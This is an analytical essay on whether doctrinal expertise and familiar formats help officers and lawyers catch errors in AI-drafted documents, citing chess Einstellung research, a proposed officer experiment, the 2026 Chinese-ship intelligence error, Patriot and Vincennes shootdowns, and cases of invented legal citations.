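The candidate masters could all find the shorter win, but none did while the familiar one was available. Having a familiar solution made strong players perform about as well as players three standard deviations below them, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions badly underestimated this effect, predicting that 59 per cent of candidate masters and 74 per cent of masters would find the shorter one.

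All the players said they kept looking for a shorter solution after finding the first. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eyes of players who reported doing this and found that they kept looking at squares that mattered for the solution they already had. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains how this happens. A familiar feature calls up a stored pattern, which directs the player's attention to whatever is relevant to it. The player therefore finds mostly information that fits the pattern, so the pattern seems right and he believes he has considered the alternatives fairly.

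They suggest that a similar process may affect perception and cite an experiment with playing cards in the wrong colours. Even when people saw a black three of hearts for a full second, they often reported a red one.

Expertise gave the chess players partial protection: the more expert they were, the more often they escaped the effect. The researchers report that players weaker than candidate masters also missed the shorter win when the smothered mate was available, so the results don't show that knowledge makes people worse than those who lack it.

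Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found another limit. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices four problems, each with a tempting, familiar move. In one problem this move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, which all the experts and most of the novices avoided. The experts also gradually looked away from the blunder. Evidently, a familiar pattern can keep experts from finding a better move while still letting them recognize a bad one, at least when the board contains everything they need to judge it.

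### An order with three errors

Suppose that the major's brigade now has a machine-drafted order for the river crossing. It has the standard paragraphs in the right sequence and reads like hundreds of orders she has seen before. It contains three errors:

- **The term.** The draft tells a cavalry squadron to "screen" the northern flank and stop any enemy force from reaching the brigade. In US Army doctrine, a screen mainly provides early warning. A unit that has to fight to protect the main force should receive a "guard" task.
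- **The bridge.** The draft sends a company of 66-tonne tanks over a bridge that it describes as "suitable for all brigade vehicles". The engineers' report rates the bridge at 60 tonnes.
- **The enemy's intent.** The draft says that the enemy will withdraw once the first tanks cross, so it assigns only one company to hold the far bank. The intelligence reports mention some trucks driving away from the river, but nothing that supports a general withdrawal.

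The table shows what the laboratory research suggests about each error. Nobody measured these effects in officers.

| Error | What would reveal it | Likely effect of knowing doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Term | The definition, which she already knows | Helps considerably |
| Bridge | The engineers' report and the tank's weight | Helps only if it leads someone to open the report |
| Intent | The absence of evidence in the intelligence reports | Uncertain, and may hinder |

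Knowing doctrine should help most with the misused term, because the major already knows what a screen is and the draft asks the squadron to do something a screen isn't meant to do. Cantor and Marsh's students were in a similar position with errors in their own field. But "screen" and "guard" are close in meaning, as Moses and Noah are, so some officers who could recite both definitions will still miss the mistake. If they do, the squadron may plan to watch and fall back while the brigade expects it to stand and fight.

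The major can learn from doctrine that a crossing plan needs a load rating and who should have supplied it, but not that this bridge holds 60 tonnes. An officer from a tank unit might know that the tank weighs 66 tonnes, but he would still need the bridge's rating. Once both figures are side by side, someone without military expertise could spot the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers who open the engineers' report notice the error 95 per cent of the time and always act on it. If they open it for 30 per cent of orders, they catch 28.5 per cent of such errors. If knowing doctrine leads them to open it for half of all orders, they catch 47.5 per cent, entirely because they check more often.

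The draft's wording makes this check less likely. "Suitable for all brigade vehicles" appears where the rating should be and sounds like the result of a calculation. A reader who expects a rating there may even remember seeing one.

Familiarity might do harm when the major reads the claim about the enemy's intent. She expects an order to say what the enemy will probably do, and this one does. Every later paragraph fits that prediction, with a small force on the far bank, an early move of the artillery and a light ammunition load. Her knowledge of doctrine leads her to ask whether the plan suits the enemy it describes, and it does. Like the chess players, she may feel that she is examining the plan critically while looking mainly at the parts that make sense together. To find the error, she would have to check the intelligence reports and notice that something is missing from them, and nothing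 in the order's form prompts her to do that. Her experience helps her little in judging the claim itself, because officers rarely get clear feedback on their judgments of intent.

A less familiar format might help her spot errors. If a captain had scribbled "enemy pulls out when we cross??" on a map, she would probably have asked why he thought so. The false report about the Chinese ship also came in a standard format, but one case isn't enough to show that the format made people believe it.

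Catching one error might also make the others harder to find. Bilalić and colleagues cite research showing that expert readers of X-rays tend to miss further abnormalities after finding one. The misused term is the easiest of the three errors for an officer who knows doctrine well to spot, and correcting it could make her feel that she has checked the order thoroughly. The doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients but left the medical error in place may have felt the same.

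### Why doctrine might protect against all three

A defender of doctrine could reply that this account treats doctrine as a template, although much of it is a method. Under US planning doctrine, staffs are supposed to separate facts from assumptions, consider the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as the most likely one, and test a plan by playing through the enemy's responses. An officer who knows doctrine well should therefore be the first to ask what evidence supports the predicted withdrawal. On this view, an officer who trusts advice because it is neatly formatted has learned how doctrinal products look but not how to apply the method.

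Laboratory evidence supports this objection. Expertise reduced the Moses illusion, the strongest chess players showed no Einstellung effect, and every expert in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment avoided the blunders. A plan that leaves one company to face a counterattack is arguably a blunder rather than just the second-best option.

But the major can't see the enemy's intentions the way a chess player sees both sides' pieces, so she can't find the mistake by working through the plan as a player would work through the moves. If she accepts that the enemy will withdraw, the plan works. A language model can also make a draft look as if it followed the method. The draft might list the withdrawal under "Assumptions" and describe the most dangerous enemy action without changing the plan to address it. An officer who checks whether the staff followed each step would find that it had.

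Doctrine probably protects officers who carry out its method by opening the intelligence reports and running the plan against an enemy who stays. But the familiarity of doctrinal form may make them less inclined to do those checks. Both effects could occur in the same officer on different days, and the available research can't establish which is larger. The case that doctrine hurts is weaker than the case that it helps with terms, because it combines findings about word lists, trivia and chess, and none of those studies tested a written plan.

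### An experiment with officers

A test would have to separate the effect of a familiar format from the effect of the content. Researchers could write short orders, each in two versions with identical facts. One version would follow the standard format, and the other would present the plan as plain notes in an unfamiliar sequence. Each officer would see only one version of each order, chosen at random, along with a folder of the engineers' data and the intelligence reports.

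Some orders would contain a single error about a term, a load limit or the enemy's intent. Most would contain none, because people catch errors more easily when errors are common. For each planted error, other officers would read a correct version, with the right term, a bridge that can carry the tanks, or a predicted withdrawal that the intelligence reports support. The researchers need these correct versions to measure how well officers tell errors from sound advice. A few orders could contain all three errors, to test whether finding the wrong term makes officers stop looking.

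The researchers should measure doctrinal knowledge with a test rather than ask officers how well they know doctrine. In the Dining Guru game, players who claimed the most familiarity tended to understand the game less well. Separate tests of engineering and intelligence skills, and a record of years served, would help distinguish doctrinal knowledge from other kinds of experience. Software should log which documents each officer opens and for how long.

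Another group of officers would receive the folder without any draft and write the key paragraphs themselves, which provides the baseline for full protection.

If the standard format hinders officers who know doctrine well, they should catch fewer intent errors in it than in plain notes, and open the intelligence reports less often. They should catch about as many term errors in the standard format as in plain notes, or more. Whether they catch bridge errors should depend mainly on whether they open the engineers' report. If they catch at least as many intent errors in the standard format as in plain notes, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a sizeable drop, the format probably does not hinder them.

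Suppose that officers catch 60 per cent of intent errors in plain notes and 45 per cent in the standard format. If each officer read one order with such an error, the study would need about 340 officers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. It would need about four times as many to show that the format's effect is 15 points larger for officers who know doctrine well than for those who don't. Having each officer read several of these orders would reduce the number needed, but not proportionally, because one officer's answers tend to be similar.

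Even then, officers who know doctrine well may differ from their colleagues in diligence or intelligence. A companion experiment could avoid this problem by teaching cadets an invented doctrine. Half of them, chosen at random, would learn one set of terms and one order format, and the other half would learn another. All would then look for errors in orders written in both, as the biology and history students did with questions from both fields. A few days of training can't reproduce twenty years of reading orders, so a null result with cadets would be weak evidence about colonels. But if the cadets missed more unsupported claims about the enemy in orders written in the version they had learned, the training would have to be the cause.

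## Incidents in military operations and the courts

Incidents can show that trained people let a serious error through while doing their own jobs, and sometimes at what stage somebody stopped it. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody reports the chatbot mistakes that an analyst corrects at her desk or the ones that everyone misses. A headquarters that catches 99 errors in 100 and one that catches 50 might each produce a single news story.

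Famous successes also don't show how often officers catch a machine's errors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in control of nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and he did not alert his superiors. His decision shows that an officer can overrule a machine under great pressure, but not that most officers would.

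### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen reported in September that the claim was false. They relied on four anonymous sources, and later accounts mostly repeat their article rather than confirm it independently.

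According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out.

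The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to a CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

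The analyst failed at one of the first two steps in the chain of checking, noticing and overriding, but the published accounts don't show which. The analyst may never have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, or may have compared them and seen nothing wrong, which is easy to imagine if the manifest listed industrial parts with both civilian and military uses. A rule that analysts must reread the source would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would take someone who knows about nuclear equipment, and a special operations analyst may know little more about that than a layman.

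The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders treated the report as accurate. Officials seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they re-examined the report, so most readers probably thought they were trusting a colleague. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but that label fits the analyst better than the commanders. Knowing how chatbots fail would have helped little if a reader didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion.

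Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the report's familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Research on how familiar forms affect expert readers makes this plausible, but none of the accounts includes a reader's explanation of why he believed the report.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers didn't ask where their data came from or tell their colleagues how uncertain it was. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where its data came from.

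### Did experience fail, or work late?

The incident could show that experience repeatedly failed to catch the error, since the analyst passed it on and the people who received the report launched aircraft because of it. It could also show that experience worked, but late. Somebody looked again, found the error and stopped an operation already under way, which is probably much harder than correcting a draft.

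Both readings can be true of the same people. Suppose three officers read each false report in turn, and each catches 36 per cent of errors, the invented rate given earlier for a careful expert. Each officer misses most errors, but together they catch 74 per cent. At the hurried expert's rate of 14 per cent, the three together catch only 36 per cent. These figures assume that each officer judges the report independently. If the second and third officers assume the first has checked it, they catch far fewer of the remaining errors.

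Which reading is right depends on why the officials looked again. If an officer thought that the cargo or the route sounded wrong, her experience deserves the credit. If somebody always reviews the intelligence before a boarding, the credit goes mainly to the procedure, and a less experienced officer might have found the same error. New information from another agency might also have prompted the review.

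Keating wrote on October 2 that it was still unclear how the error was discovered. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered it, but the passage that Slashdot quotes attributes the discovery to "officials" and mentions the analyst only as the report's author. The Jerusalem Post seems to have misread the sentence.

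The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which oversees forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account appeared in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The ranks and experience of the people involved are also unknown, so the case is weak evidence about any particular kind of expertise.

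The error may not have been unusual. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but it gives no number. Schuler notes that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and share no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. That is sensible, but the intelligence report could have seemed to pass this test because the chatbot had drawn on open sources, signals intelligence and information about the manifest. A reader might have counted three sources, though possibly none of them supported the claim about nuclear components, so someone had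 to open each one and check its information about the cargo.

Officers can do that for one ship more easily than for a long list of targets. According to Keating, the Maven Smart System, an AI command-and-control system made by Palantir, enabled the US military to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people share the work and can prepare some of it in advance. One strike that day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data in the system was the likely cause, and Maven's role remains in question. Palantir has since changed the system to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

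Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified people as Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. An officer who approves targets this way catches almost none of the system's errors, however much he knows, because he hardly checks its output.

### Patriot crews who trusted the system

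Patriot crews in 2003 had much less time than the officers in the ship case. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. On March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars.

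The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They checked by sending the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly but got no answer, and the board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so the crew had less information about what else was in the air. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

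The board described the crew as fully trained, but that training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of on how to recognise a false alarm. The case shows that training can fail to protect people, and can even teach them to rely on the machine. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes the officer who made the decision as a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training, so the case provides little evidence about long experience.

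Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew accepted the wrong classification and also misunderstood what their own order would do. The second mistake came from a gap in their knowledge of the machine rather than of air defence.

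A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose the system mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. It would have produced about ten false missile alarms alongside the nine real ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about half the time. The real proportion would differ, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot and several batteries could track the same one. But the example shows why a crew judging an alarm needs to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as how accurate the system is overall. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

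### The crew of the Vincennes

The Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Writers often contrast this case with the Patriot shootdowns, as an error in which a crew acted against correct output from a machine.

The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, fits the view that the crew misread their display rather than distrusted it. One crew member reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the aircraft was sending a civilian code. Others then told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers had been a naval officer for more than twenty years. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

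Fogarty's report attributes the false readings to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which the sailors, once they believed they were facing an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Rogers then accepted wrong advice from his own crew. The case is quite good evidence that people under attack can misread a working display as showing what they expect.

David Carlson, another experienced officer, commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby and had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. In a 1989 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, he wrote that he had doubted the identification as an F-14 but had not pushed for anyone to check it again. His judgment was correct, but it didn't help the people aboard the airliner because he never challenged the other ship. In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody evidently did speak up, or had a procedure that made speaking up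 unnecessary.

### Lawyers and judges who passed invented cases

The courts have a larger record of professionals who failed to catch fluent but false statements. Lawyers cite earlier decisions in their written arguments, and language models sometimes invent these decisions, with plausible names, dates and reference numbers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such inventions, which had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025.

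This count can't be turned into an error rate either. It leaves out inventions that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed, and courts handle millions of documents. Many of the entries also involve people who represented themselves, and those entries aren't evidence about expertise. The individual cases are more useful, because judges often made the lawyers explain exactly what they had done.

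| Case | Who let the false material through | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Two lawyers at one firm | The airline's lawyers |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, 2025 | Lawyers at two firms | A retired judge handling part of the case |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia, 2025 | A lawyer, then the trial judge | The opposing party, on appeal |
| CorMedix securities case, New Jersey, 2025 | A federal judge's office | A lawyer for the company |
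| Challenge to a state law on diversity programmes, Mississippi, 2025 | A federal judge's office | The state's lawyers |

In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz, who had practised law for more than thirty years, used ChatGPT for research and got six decisions that did not exist. He checked whether one of them was real by asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, and got a false confirmation. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document without reading the cases, and later explained that he had worked with Schwartz for over 25 years and had no reason to doubt him. The officers who trusted the report about the Chinese ship may have reasoned similarly.

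The court eventually ordered the two men to produce the decisions, and they submitted texts that ChatGPT had written. Judge Kevin Castel described the legal analysis in one of them as "gibberish". A legal expert could therefore tell that the decision was invented by reading it, but could judge almost nothing from the citation alone.

The lawyers in *Lacey* failed partly because of how they divided the work. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to a second firm, whose lawyers put it into their brief without knowing that AI had been used. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge, wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the citations. He found the error because he looked them up to learn more, not because his years on the bench had made him suspicious. When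 he asked about two of the citations, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that removed those two but left several other errors.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors. Neals's order included false quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. Wingate's named parties who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and quoted words that weren't in the state law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

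The judges said that the review that should have caught the errors never took place, so these cases don't show that federal judges can't recognise a false quotation. Each order still went out under a judge's name, and a party to the lawsuit had no way to know that it had skipped that review. A commander who receives an estimate signed by a senior officer is in a similar position.

### What a check costs and who makes it

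A lawyer can check whether a decision exists in a minute or two using a legal database. Checking the six invented decisions in *Mata* would have taken perhaps ten minutes, and the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Lacey*, the two firms had to pay about $31,000. Checking that a real decision supports the argument takes longer because somebody has to read it, but lawyers did this routinely before they had language models. Difficulty and lack of skill therefore don't explain why the lawyers in these cases skipped the quicker check.

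Checking seems less worthwhile before anyone knows there is an error. A lawyer who has spent two or three hours checking a hundred citations and found them all sound may put off checking the next hundred. The intelligence analyst might have needed only a few minutes to reread the information about the manifest, or a specialist's opinion on an obscure part. Either would have taken far less effort than sending up aircraft, but only if the analyst could tell that this report, unlike the others, would lead to an operation.

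An opposing lawyer has a better reason to check, because she has to answer each decision that the other side relies on and gains if one turns out to be false. In four of the five cases in the table, the error came to light through someone whose side it had hurt or could hurt. These people probably found the errors because they checked, and they did not need more legal knowledge than the lawyers and judges who had missed them.

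Opponents don't find every false citation, and the table would look the same if they found only a small share. Some have no lawyer, and some may not bother with a citation that doesn't affect the result. An invented decision is also unusually easy to detect because a search for it finds nothing, whereas a motivated reader could search hard and still be unable to disprove a wrong prediction about an enemy's plans.

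Nobody outside a military staff normally has both access to its drafts and a reason to challenge them. A commander could give one officer the job of looking for false claims in each important draft, along with access to the sources and the authority to hold the draft back. That officer wouldn't have an opposing lawyer's stake in winning, and might lose interest after a month of sound drafts. Planting occasional errors would give the officer something to find and let the staff measure how many were missed.

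Wingate introduced more routine checks. According to his letter, a second law clerk must now independently review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of the cited decisions. A similar rule for the report about the Chinese ship would have required the analyst to attach the intelligence about the manifest and mark the line that mentioned nuclear components, which would have been impossible if there was no such line.
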